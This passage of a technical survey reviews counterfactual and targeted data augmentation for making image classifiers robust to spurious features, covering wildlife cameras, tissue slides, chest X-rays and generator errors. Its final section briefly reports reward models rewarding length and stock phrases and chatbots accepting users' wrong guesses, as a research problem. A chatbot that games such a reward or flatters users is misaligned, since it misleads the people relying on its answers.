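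Another experiment tested a natural shift between photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Random colour changes raised average out-of-domain accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

The choice of edits mattered a lot. When Ilse and colleagues applied all ten types on their list at once, average accuracy on these pictures fell to 58.8%, well below the result without edits. Random rotation was one cause. Rotating a picture of a dog keeps the label correct but damages the core feature, because dogs in pictures usually stand upright and rotation removes that useful cue.

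But edits don't have to be perfect to help. In a simulation with five core and five spurious features, the researchers used large random noise as the edit. Noise on all five spurious features led to the same error as a regression on the core features alone. Noise on at least three spurious features still led to a lower error than no edits, even when it also affected some core features.

### Backgrounds that carry information

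Differences between data sources are often partly useful for prediction. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied classifiers that identify animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. Pictures from one camera share nearly the same background. The exact number of trees in the background is irrelevant, but the habitat is informative, even at new cameras, because an elephant is far more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. The habitat is especially helpful when the animal is blurred or half hidden.

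They divide an input's features into four kinds, according to whether a feature varies between sources and whether it helps predict the label at new sources.

| | Similar at every camera | Varies between cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Helps at new cameras | The animal's appearance | The habitat |
| Doesn't help at new cameras | The direction the animal faces | The particular trees and rocks |

A generic edit, such as flipping the picture, changes only the lower left kind. An edit meant to make all cameras look alike changes both kinds on the right. A *targeted augmentation*, as Gao and colleagues call it, changes the lower right kind and leaves the habitat unchanged.

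A linear model shows what each choice costs. Each camera has habitat attributes μ and irrelevant background attributes, all drawn at random with variance τ². Individual pictures show these attributes with noise of variance σ². The outcome is

$$y = \beta_{\text{obj}}^{\top}x_{\text{obj}} + \beta_{\text{hab}}^{\top}\mu + \text{noise}.$$

If γ² = τ²/σ², the best possible use of the habitat features lowers the squared error by

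$$B = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\,\lVert\beta_{\text{hab}}\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

Training with edits that randomise the whole background gives a loss of exactly B, however many cameras the training data include. Without edits, or with generic ones, the expected loss is at least B(1 − D/p) when D, the number of training cameras, is smaller than p, the number of background features. With so few cameras, the regression can use irrelevant background details to identify each camera, and therefore its habitat, so it puts weight on details that are uninformative elsewhere. The theory already assumes unlimited pictures from each camera, so taking more pictures doesn't help. With targeted edits, the expected loss shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

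In the simulations, five background features describe the habitat, 500 are irrelevant and γ² is 10. With 200 cameras, the formulas give an expected loss of at least 60% of B without edits, 100% of B if the edits randomise everything, and at most 6% of B if they randomise everything except the habitat.

Gao and colleagues then tested edits under three natural shifts, measuring average performance on new sources. For wildlife, they cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from a camera that had also recorded that species. For bird calls, they used spectrograms (pictures of sound) to paste each call into another recording from the same region. They also tried versions that drew on all backgrounds or regions. The table gives macro F1, which averages the F1 score over species so rare species count as much as common ones. "Best other method" covers generic edits and methods that encourage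 invariance.

| Data | No edits | Best other method | Edits using any background | Edits that keep the habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wildlife cameras | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| New microphones | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Leaving the habitat unchanged helped in both cases, as the theory predicts. But edits made without regard to habitat still beat no edits by about five points, so on these data the irrelevant details hurt performance more than the habitat information helped it.

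The largest gain was in tumour detection in tissue slides. Hospitals stain their slides in slightly different colours, and with only three training hospitals, colour happens to correlate with the diagnosis. Random changes to the stain colour raised accuracy on a new hospital's slides to 90.5%, while the best other method reached 75.3%.

Pretraining again provided part of the benefit. CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, reached 96.0% on the new hospital's slides after ordinary fine-tuning, more than the smaller network achieved with edits. Edits still raised CLIP's score to 97.1%, removing over a quarter of the remaining errors, and from 43.5 to 45.5 on the wildlife images.

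These experiments don't measure worst-case risk, and for habitat, minimising that risk conflicts with being accurate on new cameras in the wild. Gao and colleagues assume that new cameras resemble the old ones on average, so elephants still appear in savannas. A classifier that also has to work in zoos might face every pairing of species and habitat. In that case, a developer following Lemma 1 would randomise the habitat too and accept lower accuracy in the wild.

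Targeted edits also require an expert who knows how a hospital's stain or a camera's background affects the data. *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to avoid this requirement. It splits each picture into waves. The strength of the waves mostly reflects colour and texture, while their alignment preserves outlines. The method mixes the wave strengths of two pictures from different sources, keeps the alignment of the first, and blends in some pixels of the second. It beat other general-purpose methods by 3.0 points on wildlife, 4.9 on tumours, 6.4 on bird calls and 9.1 on galaxy pictures from a different telescope, and it also beat the tailored edits. However, it trains on unlabelled pictures from the new source, so it prepares a model for one known shift rather than for the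 worst of many.

### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Gao and colleagues already had outlines of the animals. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reduces the manual work to marking which patches of a few hundred pictures contain the object. A small network learns from these marks to find the object in every other picture, and a second network fills the hole left in the background. The program then pastes each object onto backgrounds drawn at random, equally often from each class, and trains the classifier on the results.

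All their tests use planted correlations and measure worst-group accuracy. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, the bird dataset described earlier, show a bird against the "wrong" background. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. The best method without edits reached 90.7%, and background swapping beat that by more than two points.

The harder test removed all 240 exceptions, so the background matched the label in every training image. Worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training. It was 27.6% for a method that concentrates on the worst group and 15.1% for one that rebalances the groups, because neither had any mismatched images to use. Background swapping still reached 92.2% because it could supply the missing combinations. The next best result, 79.1%, came from another editing method, which requires exact outlines of all the birds.

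In this experiment's control, adding strong generic edits, which blend pictures together, replace patches and alter colours, reduced worst-group accuracy from 33.4% to 15.9%. Making the images more varied was therefore not enough to improve robustness here.

Cutting out slightly too much background along with the bird made little difference, but cutting out too little of the bird sharply reduced performance, probably because parts of one bird then appeared in pictures of another.

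Current general-purpose models can be better or worse than these specialised classifiers. On artificial pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, CLIP without further training had a worst-group accuracy of 79.9% in the hardest condition, compared with 64.3% for background swapping. On Waterbirds, CLIP reached only 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow instructions, reached 70.6% on Waterbirds when Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background, and much less when they didn't.

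### Separating shape, texture and background

Cutting and pasting can't separate an object's shape from its texture. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built an image generator for this purpose. One part produces a mask m with the object's shape, another its texture f, and a third the background b. A fixed formula combines them pixel by pixel:

$$x = m \odot f + (1-m)\odot b.$$

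During training, all three parts receive the same class label, and their combined image must match one from an existing generator. Additional losses keep the parts' roles separate. They push the mask to be nearly black and white and the texture to resemble small patches cut from the object, and they penalize the background if another network still detects an object in it.

After training, shape, texture and background each receive their own random label. An image can then combine the shape of an ostrich, the texture of a strawberry and a diving scene as the background. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion such combinations. The classifier has three outputs, and each learns to predict the label of one part, so the shape output has to ignore texture and background.

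Sauer and Geiger found that several versions of one image, made from the same random noise but with different labels, were more useful than similar images generated independently. This supports the idea that close counterfactuals teach a model more than interventions alone. On digits with a planted correlation of at least 90% between the spurious signal and the label, adding more composite images always improved test results. On ImageNet, they report better out-of-domain robustness and a small loss of ordinary accuracy.

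The method depends on knowledge that isn't in the training data, because its designers decided in advance that a picture consists of an object's shape, its texture and a background. They point out that a standard generator trained on pictures where every zero is red cannot produce a green zero.

### A teacher that sorts the edits

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* requires less advance knowledge. The teacher described earlier sorts the edits, so nobody has to specify the spurious attribute.

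The procedure represents each picture as a list of numbers z from a pretrained model. A dictionary supplies directions v<sub>k</sub> in this space that correspond to properties such as hair colour. An edit changes the amount of one property from c<sub>k</sub> to c′<sub>k</sub>, the most extreme value found in real pictures:

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k.$$

A decoder converts z′ back into a picture and keeps details such as pose that z doesn't determine.

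Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which hair colour is strongly correlated with sex. When one edit turns a blond woman's hair dark, the classifier's prediction changes to "not blond". This is correct, so the teacher discards the edited picture. When another edit turns her into a blond man, the classifier also predicts "not blond". This is wrong, so the edited picture is added to the training set with the label "blond".

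The researchers measure success by what they call *Gain*, which Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, define as the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}\times 100.$$

A is accuracy averaged over the combinations of label and spurious attribute, each counted equally. It therefore measures performance on balanced data, not worst-group accuracy.

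Gain was 77 for artificial pictures of squares and 36 for hair colour, both with a planted correlation of 98%. It was 35 for tumour slides with a planted correlation of 100%, though this varied widely between runs. A method that focuses on the worst-performing group had a Gain of only 21 on the squares.

Deleting the spurious direction from the representation worked less well than training on edited images. For a linear classifier using the pretrained model's features, deletion had a Gain of 23 for hair colour, compared with 71 for edits. The researchers explain that a pretrained model stores a concept along several overlapping directions, so removing one leaves traces of the concept in the others.

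In most of these experiments, however, the teacher was a classifier trained on data without the planted correlation. A developer who had such a classifier would not need to repair the biased one. A person can take the teacher's place by looking at a set of before-and-after pictures for each direction and making one decision for the whole set. With ten directions, five classifiers and 100 edits per direction, that takes ten decisions instead of 5,000. For the squares, these decisions worked as well as the automatic teacher. For hair colour, Gain fell from 33 to 21 because some directions changed several properties at once.

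One test used a naturally occurring correlation in ImageNet, where a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied partly on a view down a railway track. After one round of edits, with one of the researchers as the teacher, average group accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. This result is fragile because the original classifier had misclassified only two of the 45 test pictures with tracks, and many of the edits had rearranged the whole scene.

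### New backgrounds from a diffusion model

Background swapping can use only the scenes in the training set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) instead uses the image generator FLUX to generate four new backgrounds around each object from prompts such as "lake" or "forest".

They first use these pictures to train the network with a contrastive loss that treats pictures of the same object as matching. Like the conditional variance penalty, this loss uses a record of which pictures show the same object. They then train the network on labelled pictures with a method that concentrates on the group it handles worst, which requires a label for every picture's surroundings.

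The table gives worst-group accuracy. Waterbirds has a planted correlation, while MetaShift and NICO++ consist of ordinary photographs sorted by context.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| Concentrating on the worst group, no new images | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced data | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
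| Recombining parts of the training images | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| Yadav and colleagues | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

The improvement over ordinary training is large, but much of it doesn't require a generator. On Waterbirds and NICO++, retraining the last layer on balanced data did nearly as well. Generated backgrounds had a clear advantage over methods without new images only on MetaShift. Even there, recombining parts of existing images came within about three points, and results varied by about two points between runs.

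How the network used the pictures also mattered. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the contrastive stage and trained directly on the generated pictures, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6%. The same kind of worst-group training without generated pictures reached 91.6%, although other details of the training differed.

### Edited X-rays and newly generated ones

If edits help because they change one factor in a real picture, they should be more useful than pictures generated from scratch with the same balance of attributes. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* makes this comparison on chest X-rays with an artificial correlation between sex and pleural effusion. At a bias level of 95%, for example, 95% of the men in the training data are healthy and 95% of the women have the disease.

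The researchers trained a generator on the biased data and produced one artificial X-ray for each real one, with the proportions reversed. The artificial X-rays were either edits of real ones or new images. The researchers then trained a classifier on the real and artificial images together and tested it on data without the planted correlation. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random healthy one. AUC is an average measure, and guessing gives 50%.

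They also varied how many of the training images had labels. The table shows some of the results for a generator that follows assumed causal relations between age, disease and lung volume.

| Labelled images | Bias level | No artificial images | New images | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% (no correlation) | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| All | 95% | 81.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| All | 100% | 50.3 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
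| 1% | 50% (no correlation) | 78.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| 1% | 95% | 72.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

When all the real images had labels, adding artificial images made almost no difference without a correlation, but edits added 2.5 points at a bias level of 95%. This suggests that the gain came from weakening the correlation. With few labels, the gain was largest when there was no correlation to weaken, so it must have another source. The generator could also learn from the unlabelled X-rays, and the classifier probably learned some of that information from the generator's images.

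Edited images worked better than new ones when there were plenty of labels, but worse when there were few. Averaged over all settings, new images did slightly better, with an AUC of 82.3 compared with 81.7 for edits. The researchers' explanation is that edits look more realistic because they start from a real X-ray, but are less varied, especially when there are few labelled X-rays to edit.

Neither approach worked at a bias level of 100%, where every man in the data is healthy and every woman has the disease. A generator trained only on these data cannot learn which differences between the images are due to sex and which to disease. Background swapping worked on Waterbirds, where the correlation was also perfect, because people had marked where the birds were.

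The study also includes a natural shift, to X-rays from a separate collection called MIMIC. With labels for 10% of the training images, AUC rose from 87.3 without artificial images to 89.7 with edited images and 89.2 with new ones. The gap in performance between men and women fell only from 2.1 to 1.9 points with edited images, so most of the improvement didn't come from narrowing that gap.

### The intervention or the extra images?

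Even at a bias level of 95%, edits recovered only about a quarter of the AUC lost to the planted correlation. This may be because the data are balanced only for a classifier that can't distinguish real images from artificial ones. Half of the men in the combined data are healthy, but the share is 95% among the real images and 5% among the artificial ones. A classifier that detects traces of the generator can still use sex to predict disease in real X-rays and apply the opposite rule to artificial ones.

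The study doesn't test this explanation, but evidence from ordinary photographs makes it plausible. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes classifiers trained on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. The classifiers could learn to do well on the generated images and badly on the real ones, which suggests that the two kinds overlap very little, even with recent generators. In normal training, though, performance on real and generated images still tended to rise and fall together. An edit that keeps most of a real picture may also be harder to recognise than these images, which were generated from scratch. Training only on composites, as Roder and Schweighofer do, reduces the problem, because every picture then has similar traces whether or not the background matches the object.

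A generator might help because it changes the right attribute or because it brings in knowledge from the many images it was trained on. For background swapping, this outside knowledge seems to matter little. When Roder and Schweighofer filled the holes in their backgrounds with the picture's average colour instead of using a pretrained network, worst-group accuracy fell by only about two points. The X-ray generator was trained on the same collection as the classifier, so outside images can't explain its results either.

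This is harder to rule out for generators such as FLUX. A fair comparison would instead use suitable real pictures retrieved from the generator's training data. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) does this for ordinary classification and finds that retrieved real images work better than generated ones. To find out why, the researchers used a generator to alter the retrieved images by varying amounts, which added typical flaws but kept much of the content. Even slight alterations reduced accuracy for types of aircraft, but accuracy on the broader categories of ImageNet fell only after fairly strong ones. Heavily altered aircraft pictures that still showed details such as the right arrangement of engines were much better training data than fully generated ones. The generator's disadvantage therefore came partly from visible flaws and partly from incorrect content.

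That study doesn't involve spurious attributes, and the main comparisons of generative edits described above don't include retrieved images. For hair colour, a simple test would be to search the generator's training data for real photographs of blond men and add as many of them as there were edits. For a rare disease or an unusual combination of object and place, the search might find nothing, leaving no real photographs to compare with the edits.

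## How much harm do imperfect edits do?

The harm from imperfect edits depends more on the kind of error than on how many edits contain it. An edit that changes the spurious attribute too little mostly wastes effort. Edits that damage the core feature, or that appear with only one label, can leave a classifier relying on a spurious feature.

### Lemma 2

The earlier guarantee for training on edited notes requires perfect edits. In Lemma 2, Feder, Wald and colleagues drop this requirement. For a given classifier h, with probability at least 1 − δ,

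$$R_{P_\perp}(h) \;\leq\; \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} d\big(\hat{P}_c,\, P_c\big) + \lambda_{\text{aug}}.$$

The left side is again the error rate under the unconfounded distribution $P_\perp$, and the first two terms on the right are the earlier bound for perfect edits. The third term compares the distribution of generated notes for each caregiver, $\hat{P}_c$, with the distribution of notes that caregiver would have written, $P_c$. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of notes. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

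The remainder, λ<sub>aug</sub>, is necessary because the distance ignores labels. Suppose half the patients are ill and every real note reveals which ones. In 10% of the training notes, the generator gets this wrong, describing equal numbers of ill patients as healthy and healthy patients as ill. The overall mix of notes still matches the real one, so the distance is zero. A classifier that always gives the wrong diagnosis has an error rate of 90% on the edited data but 100% on real patients, so the remainder must be at least ten percentage points.

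The paper defines the remainder in two ways. The main text takes the best classifier for the edited data and the best classifier for $P_\perp$, and subtracts the second's error under $P_\perp$ from the first's. Here the same classifier is best for both, so the difference is zero and the bound fails. The appendix instead adds the second classifier's error on the edited data to its error under $P_\perp$. This gives the required ten points, and the proof supports this version, but it makes the bound loose. Even with perfect edits, the remainder is twice the lowest achievable error, which makes it 40 points in the example with two cues. Using a distance between joint distributions of notes and labels would make the remainder unnecessary, but estimating that distance requires knowing which edits still fit their labels.

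Lemma 2 also bounds the average error, not the worst-case risk. With K equally likely attribute values, the worst-case risk can be up to K times the error under $P_\perp$, because all the mistakes may occur with one caregiver's style. With eight caregivers, an average error of 5% could mean a worst-case risk of 40%.

### Edits that go only part of the way

Feder, Wald and colleagues ran a simulation with eight attribute values, in which reweighting outperformed only badly wrong edits. Each value c shifts the spurious features towards its own centre, μ<sub>c</sub>, so a perfect edit from value a to value c adds μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>a</sub>. The researchers multiplied this shift by a random number centred on a chosen strength between 0 and 1, then measured accuracy under $P_\perp$.

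Weak edits lowered accuracy mainly when the attribute and the label were strongly correlated. But even then, training on edits with a strength of only 0.2 beat the alternatives.

This result compares two imperfect methods and doesn't establish robustness. At a strength of 0.2, about 80% of the original covariance between the label and the spurious features remains in the edited data. The simulated errors are also of a mild kind, since they leave the core features unchanged and every copy still fits its label.

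### Three errors in the two-cue example

In the earlier example, the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time and the attribute C agrees 90% of the time. An editor adds a copy of every example, flipping C in the copy and keeping the label unchanged.

**Some edits change nothing.** If only a fraction q of the edits flip C, its agreement with the label in the combined data is

$$\tfrac12\big[0.9 + 0.9(1-q) + 0.1q\big] = 0.9 - 0.4q.$$

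The most accurate rule still follows C when this exceeds 0.8, which happens when q is below 0.25. When q is above 0.25, the rule follows the core feature. Edits that succeed slightly more than one time in four therefore lead to the same rule as edits that always succeed, unless the model weighs many graded cues.

When a label-preserving edit fails, the result is a duplicate with the right label, but a failed label-flipping edit puts the wrong label on an unchanged text. If a fraction q of label-flipping edits succeed, the core feature agrees with the label in a fraction 0.5 + 0.3q of the combined data, while C agrees with it in half regardless of q. At q = 0.6, close to the success rate that Dixit and colleagues found for GPT-3, the core feature agrees with the label in 68% of the data. The classifier still relies on the core feature but gives it less weight than its true reliability warrants.

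**The edits also reverse the core feature.** If every edit flips both cues and keeps the label, the 720 examples in which both cues agree with the label produce 720 copies in which neither does. The combined data contain 740 examples in which both cues agree with the label, 740 in which neither does, 260 in which only the core feature does, and 260 in which only C does. Each combination of cues appears equally often with both labels, so the cues no longer help predict the label.

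Partial damage can be harmful too. Suppose the text's length agrees with the label 75% of the time, independently of the other cues given the label, and the editor doesn't change the length. With perfect edits, the most accurate rule follows the core feature over length. If 30% of the edits also reverse the core feature, its odds of being right fall to 2.9 to 1 when it conflicts with C and 2.2 to 1 when it agrees with C. Length's odds of being right are 3 to 1, so the most accurate rule now follows length.

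**The editor changes only one class.** If only examples with label 1 get an edited copy, any trace of editing identifies the label. A classifier that detects these traces can predict 1 when they are present and follow C otherwise. Real inputs contain no traces, so the classifier follows C on them, as it would have without the edits. Even undetectable edits leave a problem, because the examples with label 0 still link C to the label. Sen and colleagues' sexism data had a similar flaw, since every edited post was harmless.

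| Edits | Most accurate rule on the combined data | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Follow the core feature | 80% |
| Over three quarters leave C unchanged | Follow C | 0% |
| 30% reverse the core feature, length also predicts the label | Follow length | 0% |
| All reverse the core feature | No rule beats guessing | Undetermined |
| Only label 1 edited, no traces | Answer 1 unless both cues indicate 0 | 40% |
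| Only label 1 edited, visible traces | Answer 1 if there are traces, otherwise follow C | 0% |

Editing both classes at the same rate stops the traces of editing from predicting the label on their own. Rewriting the originals as well can give every text similar traces.

### Why biased data produce biased edits

A generator often learns from the same data as the classifier it is meant to help. Suppose nearly all the blond people in a collection of portraits are women. One network learns to turn dark-haired portraits into blond ones, while a second learns to distinguish the results from real blond portraits. Making a man's face more feminine makes the edited portrait harder to distinguish from the real ones, so the first network learns to change sex along with hair colour.

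Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, measure how strongly common causes link two attributes, Z₁ and Z₂, when neither attribute causes the other. Setting Z₂ from outside then has no effect on Z₁, so any difference between P(Z₁ | Z₂) and P(Z₁ | do(Z₂)) comes from the common causes. They add up this difference in both directions and get twice the mutual information:

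$$\mathbb{E}\log\frac{P(Z_1\mid Z_2)}{P(Z_1\mid do(Z_2))} + \mathbb{E}\log\frac{P(Z_2\mid Z_1)}{P(Z_2\mid do(Z_1))} = 2\,I(Z_1;Z_2).$$

For two balanced binary attributes, the measure is 0 bits if they are independent, 1.06 bits if they match in 90% of images, and 2 bits if they always match.

Reddy and colleagues base their correction on CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images from one collection to another and back. They add contrastive losses that train the networks to separate the features an edit should change from those it should keep. They then train the classifier to represent images of the same class similarly, regardless of their other attributes. They report that the method works even at about 95% confounding and that it improved classifiers on digits and celebrity photographs. The method requires labels for the attributes.

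Rare exceptions to the correlation make a large difference. In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own narrow range of hues. In one version of the data, 1% of the images had a random hue instead. The researchers also tried *resampling*, which draws a digit and a hue independently and picks a training image with that combination. The table shows how far the hue moved when one generator changed the digit, as a percentage of the full hue range.

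| Training data | Without resampling | With resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Hue independent of the digit | 1.3 | not needed |
| Hue follows the digit, 1% exceptions | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hue follows the digit, no exceptions | 10.4 | 6.4 |

With a different setting, the same type of generator had an average error of 8.5 on the data with exceptions, and results varied widely between runs. Resampling reduced the average error to 2.3. When the data has no exceptions, there are no examples of the missing combinations to resample. The X-ray generator in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* had the same problem when sex and disease matched perfectly.

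That study also compares three ways of deciding what else should change when an edit changes one variable. The first keeps all other variables fixed, the second changes them according to their correlations, and the third follows an assumed causal graph. In the graph for X-rays, age affects pleural effusion, and both affect lung volume, so changing the effusion should not change the patient's apparent age. The estimated age changed by 9.7 years with the correlation-based generator, compared with 3.5 and 3.8 years with the other two. The causal generator lost its advantage when the researchers deliberately reversed the arrows in a graph for digits, and it then did about as badly as the worse of the other two.

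Edits can damage the core feature even when the generator uses the right causal graph. Changing lung volume should leave the disease unchanged, but the causal generator flipped the apparent disease status 31% of the time, and the correlation-based generator did so 56% of the time. In the two-cue example, damaging the core feature in 30% of edits was enough to make the model rely mainly on length.

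### Several counterfactuals can fit the same data

Better generators and unlimited data can't remove all these errors. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and their labels almost never determine what an image would have looked like if one feature had been different, even when the causal graph is known.

In their example, 20% of the young people and 40% of the old people in a collection of portraits have grey hair. An editor makes a young man without grey hair look old. Three models reproduce the data perfectly but give different probabilities that he has grey hair in the edited picture.

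| How grey hair arises | Probability that his hair turns grey |
|---|---|
| Separate, independent chances decide a person's hair colour when young and when old | 40% |
| Some people are grey at any age, and age turns some of the others grey | 25% |
| A hidden cause of age determines hair colour, and age itself has no effect | 0% |

The causal graph contains an arrow from age to hair colour, which rules out the third model but not the first two. If no hidden cause links age and hair colour, the data limit the answer to between 25% and 50%. If we also assume that ageing never removes grey hair, the answer is exactly 25%, but that assumption comes from knowledge about people, not from the portraits.

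Features without labels add another difficulty. If half the people in each age group smile, ageing someone might leave their expression unchanged, or it might make every smiling person serious and every serious person smile. Both models fit the data. Pan and Bareinboim therefore offer a weaker guarantee. The user lists the labelled features that matter, and the generator only has to keep its results for those features within the range that the data and the graph allow.

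This problem matters less for pooling than it first appears. The first two models both give grey hair to 40% of the young people they age and differ only in which people get it. The augmented risk depends on how often each edited picture appears with each label, so if hair colour carries no further information about the label, both models lead to the same classifier. The third model does change the training data, because only 20% of the people it ages have grey hair. A consistency penalty compares two pictures of the same person, so differences between the first two models also affect it.

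Other researchers look for restrictions on the generator that leave only one possible counterfactual for each image, as in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025). Whether that counterfactual is guaranteed to be correct depends on whether the real process behind the images satisfies those restrictions.

### Composition, effectiveness and reversibility

Researchers usually check edits indirectly because nobody can photograph the same person at the same moment with a different age. Monteiro and colleagues derive three checks from properties that hold in every causal model. Let f(x, c, c′) be the generator's edit of image x from attribute value c to c′, d a distance between images, and A a program that reads the attribute from an image.

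$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Composition:}\quad & d\big(x,\; f(x,c,c)\big)\\
\text{Effectiveness:}\quad & \text{how closely } A\big(f(x,c,c')\big) \text{ matches } c'\\
\text{Reversibility:}\quad & d\big(x,\; f(f(x,c,c'),\,c',\,c)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Composition checks that setting an attribute to the value it already has leaves the image unchanged. Effectiveness checks that the attribute takes its new value, and reversibility checks that undoing the edit restores the original. Repeating the composition and reversibility checks exposes gradual drift. After ten edits that should have changed nothing, one generator's digits were 17.4 units from the originals, almost as far as those from a generator that ignored the original image (19.0 units).

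A program that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, and only the effectiveness score can show that it does nothing. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore treats the three scores as inconclusive unless one generator beats another on all of them. The scores often conflict. When Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles in celebrity photographs, retaining more information from the original reduced the composition error from 20.9 to 3.7 but also lowered the effectiveness score from 0.93 to 0.85. Other measures that reward closeness to the original image also favour edits that change very little, as *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* points out.

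The checks also can't identify the right causal model. The three explanations of grey hair are all causal models, so they all satisfy the properties underlying the checks, but they imply different edited pictures. And if two different originals should lead to the same edited image, even a correct generator can't reliably restore each original from it, so a poor reversibility score doesn't always indicate a bad edit.

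Measured effectiveness depends on the program A, which is usually a classifier that makes errors of its own. Monteiro and colleagues trained one on digits whose hues were correlated with their labels, with 1% exceptions. It recognised 90.7% of digits in unbiased test images, compared with 99.2% for a classifier trained on unbiased data. Resampling raised the first figure to 96.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so a biased classifier may still be useful for comparing them. Its absolute scores are less trustworthy, because it may accept an edit that changes only the cue it has learned to rely on.

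*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* suggests a stricter composition test, which checks whether different sequences of edits with the same end point produce the same image. This can expose inconsistent generators, but a generator that passes may still be wrong.

### Attribute amplification

*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes a generator trained to make more effective edits, using classifiers that check whether the edited images have the intended attributes. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training exaggerates attributes that should stay the same.

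They traced the problem to hard labels. Suppose an X-ray shows a mild pleural effusion, and an edit should change only the patient's apparent sex. A hard label records the disease only as present, so the generator gets a better score by making the effusion more obvious. A soft label records how probable the disease looked in the original. Training with soft labels substantially reduced the amplification on a large collection of chest X-rays and kept the intended edits effective.

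Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can amplify attributes for another reason. Developers often use *guidance*, which makes an image match the requested attributes more strongly. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, explain that ordinary guidance applies one weight, ω, to all attributes together:

$$P_\omega(x\mid c) \;\propto\; P(x)\,P(c\mid x)^{\omega}.$$

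If ω is 2, an image twice as likely to show the requested attributes gets four times the weight instead of twice. The request includes the attributes that should stay the same, so guidance strengthens them too. In their examples, making a person smile also made them look older and added glasses.

Their remedy gives each group of attributes its own weight:

$$P_\omega(x\mid c) \;\propto\; P(x)\prod_m P(c_m\mid x)^{\omega_m}.$$

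The developer can then give a high weight to the attribute they want to change and a lower weight to the rest. This requires knowing which attributes the edit should affect, and the formula assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image.

Xia and colleagues measured amplification by how much better a classifier could recognise the other attributes after an edit. The table shows the change in AUC, in percentage points, after editing sex in chest X-rays.

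| Method | Change for attributes that should stay the same |
|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | +10.7 |
| Earlier generator, hard labels | +9.0 |
| Earlier generator, soft labels | +5.7 |
| Separate guidance weights | +0.6 |

With separate weights, recognition of the intended sex still improved by 7.6 points. Amplification does less harm than reversing a core feature because the label remains correct. But a classifier trained on exaggerated cases of a disease may become overconfident or miss mild cases. An edit that unintentionally exaggerates a spurious attribute can also strengthen that attribute's correlation with the label.

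More recent measurements still show substantial errors in attributes that should stay the same. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) compared four generators, including their own, on edits that change the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest. A classifier detected the new direction in 96% to nearly 100% of the edited images, but its prediction matched the original disease status in only 71% to 76%. Some of these mismatches are probably classifier mistakes, so the true rate of damage may be lower.

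In the two-cue example, even if edits reversed the core feature a quarter of the time, that feature would still agree with the label in 72.5% of the combined data, while C would agree in half. Xing and colleagues report that edits from their generator helped them detect and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on spurious features.

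## Do edited examples stop reward models and chatbots from using irrelevant cues?

Edited examples make reward models rely less on length and stock phrases, and a related kind of training makes chatbots less likely to accept a user's wrong guess. Both methods work best on the cues used in training. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's answers to predict how much people would like them, and developers train the chatbot to get high scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. If the better answers also tend to be longer, contain more lists or agree more with the user, the reward model may reward these properties instead of quality.

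### Why one rewrite gives a biased measurement

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't show whether a reward model favours length, because the longer answers may also be more accurate. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore have a language model change one attribute of each answer and estimate the average effect on the score:

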